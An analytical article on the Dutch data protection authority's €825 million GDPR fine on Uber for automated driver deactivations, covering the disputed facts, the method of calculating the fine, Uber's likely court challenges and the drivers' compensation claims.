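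The two findings are closely connected, because the specific duties in Article 13 apply to decisions that fall under Article 22. If Uber showed that employees had really made the permanent decisions on low ratings, it would also weaken the finding that it should have explained those decisions as automated. But the findings may not overlap completely, because the title of the European Data Protection Board's summary refers to insufficient information "on profiling", which can also happen when a person makes the final decision.

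### What Uber disputes

The AP and Uber disagree most clearly about permanent deactivation for low ratings. The AP says software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers on its own, and Uber says it never automated a permanent deactivation, according to Sterling. Gore-Langton instead reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivated drivers through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did.

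The words "no longer" are the newspaper's paraphrase, so they shouldn't be treated as a confession. The only statement the newspaper quotes directly is one Uber gave to Reuters. The paraphrase could describe a change in practice, or a journalist could have combined Uber's denial with the AP's statement that the violations had stopped. A court would want Uber's exact words and, much more importantly, its records.

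Uber's account logs could probably settle the point if they show when each account changed status and whether an employee or an automatic process made the change. Investigators should be able to match these entries with records of who had opened the driver's file beforehand. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, few enough for investigators to check every case.

It also matters what the software did when a driver's rating had stayed below the minimum for a set number of trips. If it automatically closed the account, Uber would struggle to show that a person had made the decision. If it only added the driver to a list for staff, investigators would need to know what the staff did with the list. Cases in which an employee let a low-rated driver stay would be especially good evidence for Uber.

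The two sides may also mean different things by "automated". Suppose an employee approves a list of forty drivers with one click. Uber might say that a person had made forty decisions. Under the regulators' guidelines, all forty would still be solely automated unless the employee had really assessed them. But if the CNIL's summary is accurate, the AP found that no human took part at all. A difference in definitions could explain that finding only if the AP overlooked the employee or didn't count the click as human involvement.

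Uber also says that temporary deactivations for suspected fraud were usually brief. That could be true even if some were much more serious. For example, if nine drivers lose access for half an hour and a tenth loses it for three weeks, most of the deactivations are brief, but the average is just over two days. To assess the claim, one would need the full range of durations and what each driver normally earned at that time of the week.

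Uber's third point, according to Sterling, is that its policies include human reviews and a chance for drivers to contest suspensions. Gore-Langton specifies that these are Uber's current policies, so the statement may reveal little about 2018 to 2022. The messages Uber sent at the time would show whether it told drivers they could appeal. Figures on how many appealed, how long they waited and how many got their accounts back would show whether appealing helped. At least some drivers had no such chance, because Uber had told all four drivers in the main Amsterdam case that it would not reconsider their permanent deactivations.

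Uber has not denied in its reported statements that software alone imposed the temporary deactivations, though it may well argue the point in court. If it won only on permanent deactivation, the AP's findings on the other two practices would still stand. The case would probably look less serious, because the permanent deactivations did the most lasting harm to individual drivers.

### Brief deactivations and later appeals

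Uber claimed that temporary deactivations were usually brief. That is relevant to whether a deactivation significantly affected the driver, but not to whether software alone made the decision.

If software blocks a driver for exactly ten minutes and then restores the account, Uber has a reasonable argument that the effect is too small for Article 22. But if the account stays blocked until an employee reads the file, the length of the block depends on how busy the staff are, and nobody knows at the start whether the driver will lose an hour or a week. A driver who gets a quick answer has faced the same decision as one who doesn't, so it seems right to assess that kind of block by what it could do to a driver.

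Repeated blocks are harder to classify. A driver who is blocked once for twenty minutes loses little, but losing twenty minutes every Friday evening could noticeably reduce his income. A court could add up such losses, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with pricing decisions. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the AP did so, or whether it excluded any very short blocks.

An appeal does not change whether the original decision was solely automated. In the statement quoted by TaxiPoint, Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions "first". Kaamel also distinguishes a person who makes the decision from one who hears an appeal against it. An appeal can still reduce the harm, which may affect the size of a fine.

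### What the AP has not published

The AP announced the fine on 21 August but did not publish the decision at the same time, although PPC Land reports that it did. The full text was still unpublished when Kaamel analysed the announcement, and the European Data Protection Board's October summary refers readers only to the announcement. The public knows the AP's reasoning from these short official texts, a spokesman's remarks and the few sentences journalists have quoted.

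In the previous case, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined the same two companies in July 2024 over data transfers. A redacted text of that decision is publicly available and sets out Uber's defences and the AP's answers to them. Nothing comparable is available for the deactivations case.

New publication rules may help. On 20 August, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026) adopted a policy of publishing GDPR fines at least ten working days after the decision, unless an exception in the Dutch law on open government applies. The policy took effect on 1 September. It does not specify whether it covers earlier decisions, and it sets no deadline for publication.

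The AP might withhold part of a decision to protect confidential business information. Uber has long argued that details of its fraud detection would help dishonest drivers, so it may ask the AP to remove them. Removing the exact settings of a fraud rule still in use would be reasonable, but Uber would have a much weaker case for removing a description of who, if anyone, reviewed a low-rated driver's file in 2019.

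Even a published decision might not include all the evidence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does not normally publish the investigation reports behind its fines, so outsiders would have to rely on what the decision quotes from the report.

For now, several important facts remain unknown:

- how many drivers the software deactivated, either temporarily or permanently;
- how long the temporary deactivations lasted;
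- which exceptions to Article 22 Uber invoked, if any, and why the AP rejected them;
- what evidence persuaded the AP that no human took part.

Wrongly blocking a few hundred drivers would be serious for each of them, but blocking tens of thousands would suggest a routine way of managing the workforce. The AP could establish a violation of Article 22 without an exact count, though judging how serious it was would be harder without at least an estimate.

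### Errors in the coverage

TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'* reports that Uber used automated systems to suspend 171 drivers. That figure is the number of French drivers on whose behalf the LDH complained, so it excludes drivers in other countries and French drivers who did not join the complaint. It may also include people who never lost access because, according to Clavey, the drivers' research had established only that some of them had been temporarily or permanently disconnected.

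Clavey also dates the complaint about deactivations to 2021, which fits the CNIL's account that the drivers added to an earlier complaint that year. This may be why the AP now refers to 171 complainants, when it counted 172 in its 2023 decision.

The AP found that no human assessed the cases before the software blocked the accounts. Some reports make this main finding sound milder. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) refers to a lack of "adequate human review", which suggests that Uber had reviewers who did their job badly.

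Reports differ on the wording of Verdier's statement. Xinhua quotes her as saying that Uber deactivated drivers "without warning", and Sterling uses the same words. TaxiPoint and PPC Land have "without pardon", and the French version in Clavey means "without any leniency". The last two phrases describe how harshly Uber acted and don't establish that it never warned a driver whose rating was falling. The official summaries don't address whether it did.

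There is also no published evidence that the software used machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data. The OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the software an AI system and places the suspended drivers in the Netherlands. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated, and a notice states that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

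*EU AI Act and GDPR* (Cooper, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that automated processing can be as simple as a fixed rule. Comparing a driver's average rating with a minimum takes one line of code. The fraud software described in the Amsterdam appeal applied dozens of rules. Some of them may have used the output of a machine learning model, but nobody has shown that they did. Uber's facial recognition does rely on machine learning, but neither the CNIL nor the European Data Protection Board lists identity checks among the practices in this decision.

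## How the fine was set and whether it is proportionate

The AP has not published its calculation of the €824,990,000 fine. It has said that it set the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover, according to Sterling, and that this turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land. The method is public, though. In May 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR*, which give national authorities a common starting point. The guidelines leave each authority a lot of discretion, but the starting ranges are narrow enough to infer roughly how serious the AP considered the case.

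### From the violation to the amount

An authority first establishes how many separate acts it is punishing. If a company breaks several rules through the same or linked uses of data, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the most serious violation. In an example from the EDPB, a data broker analyses people's shopping histories without a legal basis and also fails to tell them, which counts as one act. Uber's automated deactivations and its failure to inform drivers about them are similarly linked, so one maximum probably applies to both. The authority must still consider the second violation when it sets the amount. PPC Land notes that the AP has not said how much of the fine is for each violation.

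The authority next sets a starting amount based on the class of the violation, its seriousness and the size of the company. The GDPR has two classes of violation. The lower class, which includes poor data security, has a maximum fine of 2% of worldwide annual turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. Violations of Articles 22 and 13 fall in the higher class, which has the 4% turnover cap. The authority then rates the seriousness of the violation as low, medium or high.

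| Seriousness | Starting amount as a share of the turnover cap | As a share of turnover | On Uber's 2025 turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% | 0–0.4% | Up to €178 million |
| Medium | 10–20% | 0.4–0.8% | €178 million to €356 million |
| High | 20–100% | 0.8–4% | €356 million to €1.78 billion |

Smaller companies can get a discount on the starting amount, but a company with a turnover above €500 million cannot, because its maximum fine already rises with its turnover.

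In the third step, the authority adjusts the amount for the company's conduct before and after the violation. It may raise the fine for earlier violations or for money the company made or saved by breaking the law, and may lower it if the company acted quickly to limit the harm. A clean record and ordinary cooperation make no difference, since the EDPB considers both a company's duty.

The authority then checks that the result doesn't exceed the maximum. Finally, it considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can still raise or lower it. A company can argue that it can't pay, but it needs objective evidence that the fine would destroy its viability and wipe out most of the value of its assets, which Uber would find very hard to provide.

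### What the amount suggests about the AP's reasoning

The cap on the fine is 4% of Uber's €44.5 billion turnover, or €1.78 billion. The fine is 46% of that cap and 1.85% of turnover, a little less than one week of Uber's worldwide sales. Until the AP publishes its decision, any account of how it reached this figure is a reconstruction. Some guesswork may remain even then, because the EDPB does not require authorities to state the exact starting amount or the effect of each adjustment.

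The AP almost certainly gave the violation a high rating. With a medium rating, the starting amount would have been at most €356 million, and the AP would have had to increase it by more than 130% to reach €825 million. In one of the EDPB's hypothetical examples, the authority added 30% because a sports club had been fined for nearly the same violation two years earlier. The EDPB warns against using its examples as precedents, but an increase of more than 130% would need an extraordinary explanation.

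With a high rating, the AP could have reached €825 million in several ways. It could have started at that amount and changed nothing, started at half the cap and taken off 7%, or started at the bottom of the range and more than doubled it.

A high rating is fairly easy to defend. The EDPB lets authorities give more weight to a violation when a company uses data to evaluate people or take decisions that harm them, when those people are in a weaker position than the company, as employees are, and when the processing is central to its business. All three factors apply to software that decides who may drive for Uber. The practices also crossed borders, went on for about four years and cost drivers money. In the EDPB's example of a highly serious violation, a telephone company let others make unwanted sales calls to its customers, who suffered only nuisance. But the company had four million customers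 and ignored its data protection officer's advice.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled in a case about Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company, that an authority may fine a company only if the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* adds that the managers need not have committed the violation themselves. The ruling probably doesn't help Uber much, because the regulators' guidelines had warned companies about Article 22 before the GDPR applied. It is unclear whether the AP found intent, which would justify a higher fine, or only negligence.

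The AP's earlier fines are a more doubtful reason for an increase. The EDPB defines a previous infringement by when an authority established it, and the AP had established violations in 2023 and 2024. But Uber could not have changed how it treated drivers in 2021 in response to a fine imposed in December 2023. Both fines were also still under challenge, and the EDPB advises authorities to consider the status of earlier cases. Only the €600,000 fine of 2018 came early enough to serve as a warning, and that case was unrelated. If the AP increased the fine much because of these cases, Uber would have a good objection.

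### Why the whole group's turnover in 2025 counts

The case concerns drivers in Europe, but the €44.5 billion includes rides, food deliveries and other sales worldwide. This is because the GDPR bases the cap on the turnover of the "undertaking", a competition law term for an economic unit that may include several companies. If a parent company owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, authorities may presume that it controls the subsidiary, although the company can try to prove otherwise. Without this rule, a group could keep its fines low by giving responsibility for personal data to a subsidiary with few sales.

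In the Deutsche Wohnen judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed that a fine is based on the group's turnover, according to its French press release, *Seule une violation fautive du règlement général sur la protection des données* (2023). The English version, reproduced by IEU Monitoring, specifies that the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover in the preceding business year.

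A Danish case shows how much a fine can depend on whose turnover is used. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, the prosecutor recommended fining the furniture retailer ILVA 1.5 million kroner based on its group's turnover, but the court imposed 100,000 kroner based on ILVA's own. The appeal court asked the CJEU which turnover to use, and in February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine. Noerr's *ECJ decides on upper limit for fines for data protection violations* (2025) treats the size of the actual fine as a separate question. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* notes that when setting that amount, an authority also has to consider the real economic capacity of the company being fined.

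The CNIL reports that the AP fined Uber's American parent as well as its Dutch company, so Uber has weak grounds to complain that the AP looked beyond the Dutch company. Uber could make a stronger argument that the EDPB uses the cap to set fines as well as to limit them. The starting ranges are percentages of the cap, so a higher turnover raises the whole calculation as well as the limit. The EDPB points out that the CJEU generally accepts abstract starting points in competition cases, as long as the authority can still adapt the fine to the circumstances. That partly answers the objection, but the AP would also need to show that it did adapt the fine.

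The "preceding" year is the one before the authority's final decision. The EDPB also took this rule from competition law, and explicitly rejected using the year of the violation. Uber has grown so much that the choice of year determines whether a fine of this size would be legal. Its annual reports show revenue of about $11.3 billion in 2018, $17.5 billion in 2021 and $31.9 billion in 2022. The table converts these at approximate average exchange rates and uses the AP's figure for 2025.

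| Year of turnover | Uber's turnover | Turnover cap | The €825 million fine as a share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €9.5 billion | €380 million | 216% |
| 2021 | €14.8 billion | €590 million | 140% |
| 2022 | €30.3 billion | €1.21 billion | 68% |
| 2025 | €44.5 billion | €1.78 billion | 46% |

The caps for 2019 and 2020 fall between those for 2018 and 2021. The fine would therefore have exceeded the maximum if the AP had based it on turnover from any year from 2018 to 2021. If the AP had applied the same 1.85% to Uber's 2022 turnover, the fine would have been about €560 million.

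One justification for the rule is that a fine should matter to the company that pays it. A fine of €560 million would have been the same share of Uber's 2022 turnover as €825 million is of its 2025 turnover. The rule also lowers the fine for a company that shrinks during an investigation. Still, it is uncomfortable that a slow procedure can raise the fine for conduct that ended years earlier, when Uber had no control over how long the authorities took to draft their decision.

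### Comparison with other fines

The table compares Uber's fine with some other large GDPR fines. The companies may end up paying different amounts. Meta is appealing its €1.2 billion fine, and a Luxembourg court has sent Amazon's fine back to the regulator. The European Data Protection Board announced Google's fine in September 2026.

| Company | Fine | Authority and year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
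| Meta | €1.2 billion | Ireland, 2023 | Transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States |
| Uber | €825 million | Netherlands, 2026 | Automated deactivation of drivers |
| Amazon | €746 million | Luxembourg, 2021 | Targeted advertising |
| TikTok | €530 million | Ireland, 2025 | Transfers of users' data to China |
| Meta | €405 million | Ireland, 2022 | Children's data on Instagram |
| Google | €403 million | Ireland, 2026 | Location data |

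Uber's fine is larger relative to turnover than Meta's or Amazon's. Meta's was roughly 1.1% of its revenue of about $117 billion in 2022, the year before the fine, and Amazon's was about 0.2%. Meta's transfers also affected far more people than Uber's deactivations could have. However, Meta's users did not lose their livelihoods, and the EDPB says it wants to harmonise the method of calculating fines, not the outcome. Uber can use these comparisons to argue that its fine is unusually high, but they don't show that the AP made a mistake.

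The most useful comparison is with the €290 million that the AP fined Uber in 2024 for data transfers, because the same authority was judging the same company and also rated that violation as highly serious. The AP put Uber's 2023 turnover at about €34.5 billion, so the fine was 0.84% of turnover, barely above the bottom of the high range. The same percentage in 2026 would have produced a fine of about €374 million. Uber's growth explains only a small part of the difference, so the AP must have considered the deactivations much worse or found more reasons to increase the fine. The deactivation violations lasted longer and directly cost drivers income, which could justify a higher place in the range, but the AP needs to explain in its decision why it set the fine at more than twice the percentage.

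PPC Land also compares the fine with the €1,145,760,374 in GDPR fines that authorities across the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) imposed in 2025. Uber's fine equals 72% of that sum and is more than twice the Dutch total for the year, €353.4 million from 42 enforcement actions. These comparisons show how rare such fines are, but they don't help much in judging whether this one is fair, because a few huge cases dominate the annual figures. TikTok's fine alone made up almost half of the EEA total for 2025.

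### How many drivers Uber deactivated

Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate, partly because the practices affected few drivers, and cites the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It had about 120,000 European drivers around that time, according to the AP's announcement of the earlier fine, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, so about one in 950 lost an account over low ratings that year. If these 126 were the only people affected, the fine would be about €6.5 million per driver, which would be very hard to defend.

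But the number covers only 2021. At that year's rate, about 580 drivers would have lost their accounts over low ratings between May 2018 and the end of 2022, though 2021 may not have been typical because the pandemic was still reducing travel.

The figure of 126 also leaves out temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, which could easily have been much more common. At hypothetical rates of 1% and 10% a year, the software would have blocked 1,200 or 12,000 of the 120,000 drivers annually on suspicion of fraud. A low count of these deactivations would support Uber's objection far better than the 126 do, but Uber's reported statements don't include one. It is also unclear whether the 126 include drivers whom Uber deactivated only temporarily for low ratings.

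The AP's second finding, that Uber failed to inform drivers about the automated decisions, concerns a larger group. Drivers needed this information whether or not they ever lost access, so the failure may have affected most of the 120,000. But it did little harm to drivers who never had a problem, and the AP probably did not set a fine of this size mainly for this failure.

The EDPB also tells authorities to consider how many people a violation could have affected. In one of its examples, hospital employees who changed departments could still open patient files from their old ones. They did so at least 16 times, but the fault exposed at least 20,000 files, and the EDPB rated the violation as being of medium seriousness. The AP could argue that Uber's software similarly put every driver at risk. The comparison isn't perfect, because a file that the wrong employee can open is already badly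 protected, while a driver with an average rating of 4.9 was in little danger of losing his account over his rating.

Uber's stronger argument is that authorities may compare the number of people affected with the total when judging whether a violation is systemic. One driver in 950 is a very small share. But the software applied the same rules to all drivers, so the violation came from the design of the system even if it removed few people.

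The small number also makes it hard for Uber to argue that it had too many low-rated drivers for its staff to review. One employee spending an hour on each of the 126 files would have finished in little more than three weeks. Uber maintains that people did make the permanent decisions, so it would need this argument only if a court agreed with the AP that they did not.

### Whether old violations deserve a large fine

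Uber also bases its objection on the age of the practices. Gilbert (2026), in *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority*, describes them as "historic", and the AP agrees that Uber has stopped. The €825 million fine in 2026 was therefore not needed to end the conduct, which dates from 2022.

The EDPB distinguishes between discouraging the same company from repeating a violation and discouraging others from committing it. The first is a weaker reason for the fine here, though Uber still manages drivers with software and might automate more of the work again. The second is more convincing because other ride-hailing and delivery companies face the same choice between paying reviewers and letting software act alone. If they could avoid a serious fine by stopping once an authority started asking questions, they would have little financial reason to comply before then.

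For the same reason, the EDPB is more willing to lower a fine for measures a company takes before it learns of an investigation. Uber's violations continued into 2022, after the investigation had begun. Uber may deserve some credit for changing its system without waiting for the decision, but probably not much.

Deterrence doesn't settle how large the fine should be. The EDPB notes that deterrence depends on the likelihood of a fine as well as its size. A manager deciding in 2018 whether to hire more reviewers would probably not have worried about a penalty in 2026 that might never come. A much smaller fine in 2020 could have done more to change Uber's behaviour, and would have come in time to help some of the drivers. Making a late fine larger is a poor substitute for an earlier one, even if it is the only option an authority has left.

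The harm to drivers is a better reason for a large fine, because it did not disappear when Uber changed its software. A driver who lost a month's income in 2019 is still worse off. But how much weight this harm deserves depends on how many deactivations there were and how long they lasted, which is still unknown. If the software blocked thousands of drivers, often for days, €825 million, which is in the lower half of the high range, would be defensible. If there were only a few hundred cases and most drivers were back at work within an hour, an amount near the bottom of that range, about €356 million, would be more reasonable.

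## Uber's challenge and the drivers' claims for compensation

Neither the AP's findings nor the amount of the fine is final. Uber can contest them, first before the AP and then before two levels of court. Drivers who want compensation have to bring a separate case.

### Objection, court and final appeal

A company that disagrees with a Dutch administrative fine normally first files an objection with the authority that imposed it. It has six weeks to do so, so if the AP sent the decision on the day it was dated, Uber's deadline was 28 September 2026. The authority must then reconsider the facts, the law and the amount, and the company can submit new evidence. As a rule, the authority may not raise the fine because the company objected, so Uber risks little beyond its legal costs.

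The AP reviews its own work at this stage, which is an obvious weakness. A company can ask to skip the stage and go straight to court, which makes sense if the two sides have already exchanged all their arguments, but the AP has to agree. Otherwise the AP has six to eighteen weeks from the end of the objection period to decide, depending on whether it uses an advisory committee and extends the deadline. It should therefore decide by early February 2027, unless Uber agrees to a longer delay.

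The challenge would next go to what *GDPR Enforcement in the Netherlands* (2025), a guide by the law firm CMS, calls the "competent administrative court". This is probably the Amsterdam District Court, where administrative judges would hear the case, not the civil judges who ruled on the British drivers' claims. Dutch judges review a punitive fine more closely than most government decisions. They decide for themselves whether the amount is proportionate, and if they annul the fine they can set a new one. Either side can then appeal to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, whose ruling is final.

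Both courts can ask the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR. The district court may choose whether to do so, while the Council of State must do so when the answer is unclear and matters to the outcome. The CJEU interprets the law, and the Dutch court then applies it. A referral can add years to a case. For example, the AP announced a €525,000 fine on the Dutch tennis association in March 2020 for selling members' data to sponsors. The Amsterdam court referred questions to the CJEU in 2022 and got its answer in October 2024, after which it still had to decide the case.

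### Where Uber's three challenges stand

On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board wrote that Uber "has appealed the fine" and that there was no final judicial decision. The case may not be in court, though, because English-language accounts often use "appeal" for an objection too. After the 2024 fine, for example, *Uber slapped with $324 million fine for sharing drivers’ personal details* (Corder, 2024) reported that Uber would appeal, while CMS wrote that it intended to object. Uber has most likely filed an objection to the 2026 fine with the AP, since that is the ordinary first step.

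Uber probably hasn't had to pay the fine yet. Under the Dutch act that implements the GDPR, an objection suspends the fine until the authority decides on the objection, and an appeal to the district court suspends it until the court rules. In Britain, by contrast, Uber paid about $1.8 billion in disputed VAT so that its appeal could go ahead, and it expected to get the money back with interest, according to its report for the first quarter of 2026 (Uber, 2026).

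In August 2026, Uber was still challenging both the €10 million fine of 2023 and the €290 million fine of 2024, according to the AP's statement as reported by PPC Land. The first challenge had by then lasted more than two and a half years. PPC Land lists an objection to the 2023 fine and an appeal against the 2024 one, but does not give the stage of either case. Uber is therefore contesting three Dutch fines totalling almost €1.125 billion.

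### What Uber has set aside

Under American accounting rules, a company must record a legal loss once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If Uber recorded a loss for the Dutch fine, that would show that its management thinks a loss is probable, but it would not be an admission.

Uber announced its third-quarter results on 4 November 2026. An automated summary of the filing, secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), does not mention the fine. It gives Uber's net income for the quarter as $512 million. The fine, about $966 million, is nearly twice that amount.

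According to the summary, Uber's operating income was $1.4 billion under standard accounting rules and $2.3 billion by the company's own measure, which leaves out certain costs. In its first-quarter accounts, the costs Uber separated from its ordinary results included changes in its legal and regulatory reserves. The gap of about $0.9 billion is large enough to include most or all of the Dutch fine, but it could equally come from other lawsuits, tax disputes or acquisition costs, and the summary doesn't break it down. Uber had a similar but smaller gap a year earlier, when it took a $479 million charge for legal and regulatory matters that it did not identify (Smith, 2025).

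Uber's accounts from before the fine are more detailed but not much more useful. At the end of March 2026, Uber had set aside $1.8 billion for all its legal, regulatory and non-income tax matters worldwide. The note on these matters describes disputes over drivers' employment status in California, Switzerland and France at length, but covers data protection only in general terms. Uber expected that no reasonably possible loss would materially harm its business. Two of the three Dutch fines were already pending, so it presumably considered them manageable.

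### Uber's arguments on the facts

The AP has to prove the violation, and any real doubt should benefit Uber. This makes the case harder for the AP than the 2023 appeal was for the drivers. According to the CNIL, the AP found that no human took part in permanent deactivations. Uber could refute this by producing records of employees who assessed low-rated drivers' files before the accounts closed.

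Such records would be Uber's best evidence, but the AP investigated for years and Uber had the chance to respond before the decision. If convincing records exist, it is odd that they did not persuade the AP, or at least lead it to describe the practice less absolutely. Uber may have produced records that the AP judged inadequate, in which case the court would have to apply the test of meaningful human intervention after all.

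A win on this point would cover only one of the three practices, and Uber would still have to address the temporary deactivations. It has said that these were usually brief and that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. But in its reported statements, Uber does not claim that anyone reviewed a driver's file before the software blocked the account.

### Uber's arguments on the law

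Uber has little to gain from arguing that Article 22 protects only drivers who object, because the CJEU rejected that reading in the SCHUFA case. Uber could also argue that punishing a company for misreading an unsettled law is unfair, but a company can be negligent without knowing that it is breaking the law, and regulators had given early warning in their guidelines.

The argument that brief deactivations do not significantly affect drivers is much more open. The CJEU has not said how long someone must be without work before the effect is significant. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both concerned refused contracts, which are closer to a permanent deactivation than to half an hour offline. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was willing to add up the effects of many small pricing decisions in a case against Uber, but an administrative court doesn't have to follow that civil judgment. Whether brief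 deactivations affect drivers significantly is the question most likely to reach the CJEU.

Uber might also argue that it had to block suspected fraudsters immediately to perform its contracts with drivers. Neither CJEU judgment settles how strictly to read this contract exception. A court could accept the argument for some kinds of fraud and reject it for others, which would narrow the violation the AP found. To rely on the exception, Uber would also have to show that it offered drivers a human review and a chance to contest the decision at the time.

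Uber could also argue that the fine came too late for some of the deactivations, though it has not said so in public. Dutch law generally gives an authority five years after a violation to impose a fine of this size. If every deactivation was a separate violation, the AP was too late to punish those before 17 August 2021, and most of the period falls before that date. The AP would presumably answer that Uber ran one continuing practice, so the five years began only when it stopped in 2022. That seems the better view, because the same software applied the same kind of rule throughout. Still, a court might ask whether Uber changed the system during that time.

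### Uber's arguments on the amount

Uber's chances look best on the size of the fine. A court that agrees with every finding can still consider €825 million too much and substitute its own figure, without having to identify a legal error in the AP's method. Uber can point to the small number of drivers it says were affected, the age of the violations and the much lower percentage of turnover that the AP applied in 2024. The argument about the number of drivers will depend on figures for temporary deactivations that Uber has not published.

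A challenge to using the whole group's 2025 turnover is weaker, given the CJEU's rulings on the cap. Uber would do better to accept the cap and argue that the AP relied on it too mechanically.

Delay could also reduce the fine. Dutch courts lower punitive fines, usually by a modest percentage, when the proceedings exceed a reasonable time. That time normally runs from when the authority gives the company reason to expect a fine, not from when the investigation opens. A 5% reduction would save Uber about €41 million.

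Dutch courts have reduced or annulled AP fines before. In 2021 the district court in The Hague cut a hospital's fine for poor security of patient files from €460,000 to €350,000. A court in Utrecht annulled a €575,000 fine on VoetbalTV, a company that streamed amateur football, because the AP had taken too narrow a view of the interests that can justify using personal data. The Council of State upheld the annulment in 2022. Both fines were far smaller than Uber's, but the rulings show that Dutch judges independently review the AP's legal reasoning and the size of its fines.

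### How large fines have fared in court

Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn the headline fines on American technology companies after years of appeals. Appeals against GDPR fines have had mixed results so far.

| Company and fine | Country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, €1.2 billion | Ireland | Appeal pending in August 2026 |
| Amazon, €746 million | Luxembourg | Upheld in March 2025, later sent back to the regulator |
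| Google, €50 million | France | Upheld in 2020 |
| OpenAI, €15 million | Italy | Annulled in 2026 |
| 1&1, €9.55 million | Germany | Reduced to €900,000 in 2020 |

The success rate in these cases can't be applied to Uber. According to PPC Land, the Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine on jurisdictional grounds. That is a poor precedent for Uber because its European headquarters are in Amsterdam and the AP was plainly the lead authority. The reduction of the fine on 1&1, a German telecoms company, is more relevant. The court in Bonn agreed that the company had broken the law but considered the fine far too high for the seriousness of the violation.

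The first result of a challenge may not be final, as Amazon's case shows. Amazon lost before the administrative tribunal almost four years after it was fined, but a Luxembourg court then returned the case to the regulator. The regulator can decide again, so Amazon could still face a fine.

An easily quoted figure has made regulators' overall record look worse than it is. PPC Land reports that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines "has been annulled or is under active legal challenge", but it does not separate the fines that courts annulled from those that companies were only contesting. It attributes the figure to an analysis published in May 2026, without naming who carried it out, and lists an earlier article of its own with the same figure in the headline.

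Most of the 40% seems to consist of a few very large cases that are still undecided. Forty percent of €7.1 billion is €2.84 billion. The Meta and Amazon fines and Uber's fines of 2023 and 2024 add up to about €2.25 billion, almost four-fifths of that sum, and no court is known to have cancelled any of them for good. Among the annulled fines, OpenAI's is 0.2% of the €7.1 billion, and counting Amazon's as annulled too would raise the share to about 11%. A company with a fine of this size has good reason to challenge it, whatever its chances, because the legal fees are small by comparison.

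President Donald Trump has also criticised European fines on American technology companies, and in April 2026, four months before the AP fined Uber, a State Department official called them the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU, according to Sterling. Both complaints were about such fines in general, so neither is evidence of American pressure in this case, and a Dutch court could not lower the fine for diplomatic reasons.

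### Why the drivers get nothing from the fine

If Uber eventually pays the fine, the money will go to the Dutch treasury. This is sensible for a penalty. CMS reports that the AP's annual budget is about €49 million, so if the AP kept its fines, this one could fund it for almost 17 years. But sending the money to the treasury means that a French driver who complained in 2020 can receive nothing even if the case fully succeeds.

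Separately from the fine, Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from a violation the right to compensation from the company responsible. Sterling reports that Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.IO, told Reuters the group was preparing a class action against Uber on behalf of drivers. He did not specify a country, an amount or which drivers it would cover. The group's press release of the following day, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority*, does not mention the plan, which suggests that it was at an early stage.

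### Where drivers could sue

The GDPR lets people sue where the company has an establishment or where they live, so French drivers could choose between the Netherlands and France. The Netherlands is attractive because, since 2020, a foundation or association has been able to claim compensation there for a whole group through a collective action. These claims can cover events on or after 15 November 2016, which includes the entire period of the violation.

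The organisation has to show that it represents enough of the people concerned, has proper governance and can pay for the case. It must also persuade the court that the claim is closely enough connected to the Netherlands, which should be easy because the defendant is based in Amsterdam. People who live in the Netherlands are then part of the group unless they opt out. Those who live abroad normally have to opt in, so PersonalData.IO would have to find and sign up most of the French drivers. It could start with the existing group of about 170, but many others may have stopped driving years ago.

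Uber could object that the GDPR does not allow opt-out claims for damages. Article 80 lets an organisation claim compensation for people who have given it a mandate, where national law permits this, but its paragraph on organisations that act without a mandate does not include compensation. The objection would matter less for drivers who had signed up individually.

An action against TikTok on behalf of Dutch children, in which the claimants sought at least €2 billion, shows another difficulty. According to CMS, the court held that such an action can succeed only if the violation caused material damage, or if the claimants' non-material damage is similar enough to combine. An appeal was pending when CMS wrote in May 2025. Drivers are in a better position than TikTok users because lost income is material damage, but their losses vary widely. One driver may have lost two hours of work and another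 his main source of income, so the organisers would need to sort the losses into categories that a court could accept.

### What a driver would have to prove

The CJEU ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a person claiming compensation under the GDPR must prove a violation, damage and a causal link between them. The damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. If the claimant proves all three, the company is liable unless it shows that it was not at fault in any way. Compensation is meant to make up for the loss, not to punish the company.

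Causation is likely to be the hardest part. The drivers complain that no human assessed their cases, so a court would have to ask what would have happened if someone had. Suppose the software blocked two drivers for a week on suspicion of inflating their fares, and each would have earned €600 after fuel and other costs. A review on the first day would have cleared one, because his passenger had asked for the detour. He lost €600 because of the violation. The second driver really had been inflating his fares, and an employee would have blocked him too. He might get nothing, even though Uber broke the law in the same way in both cases.

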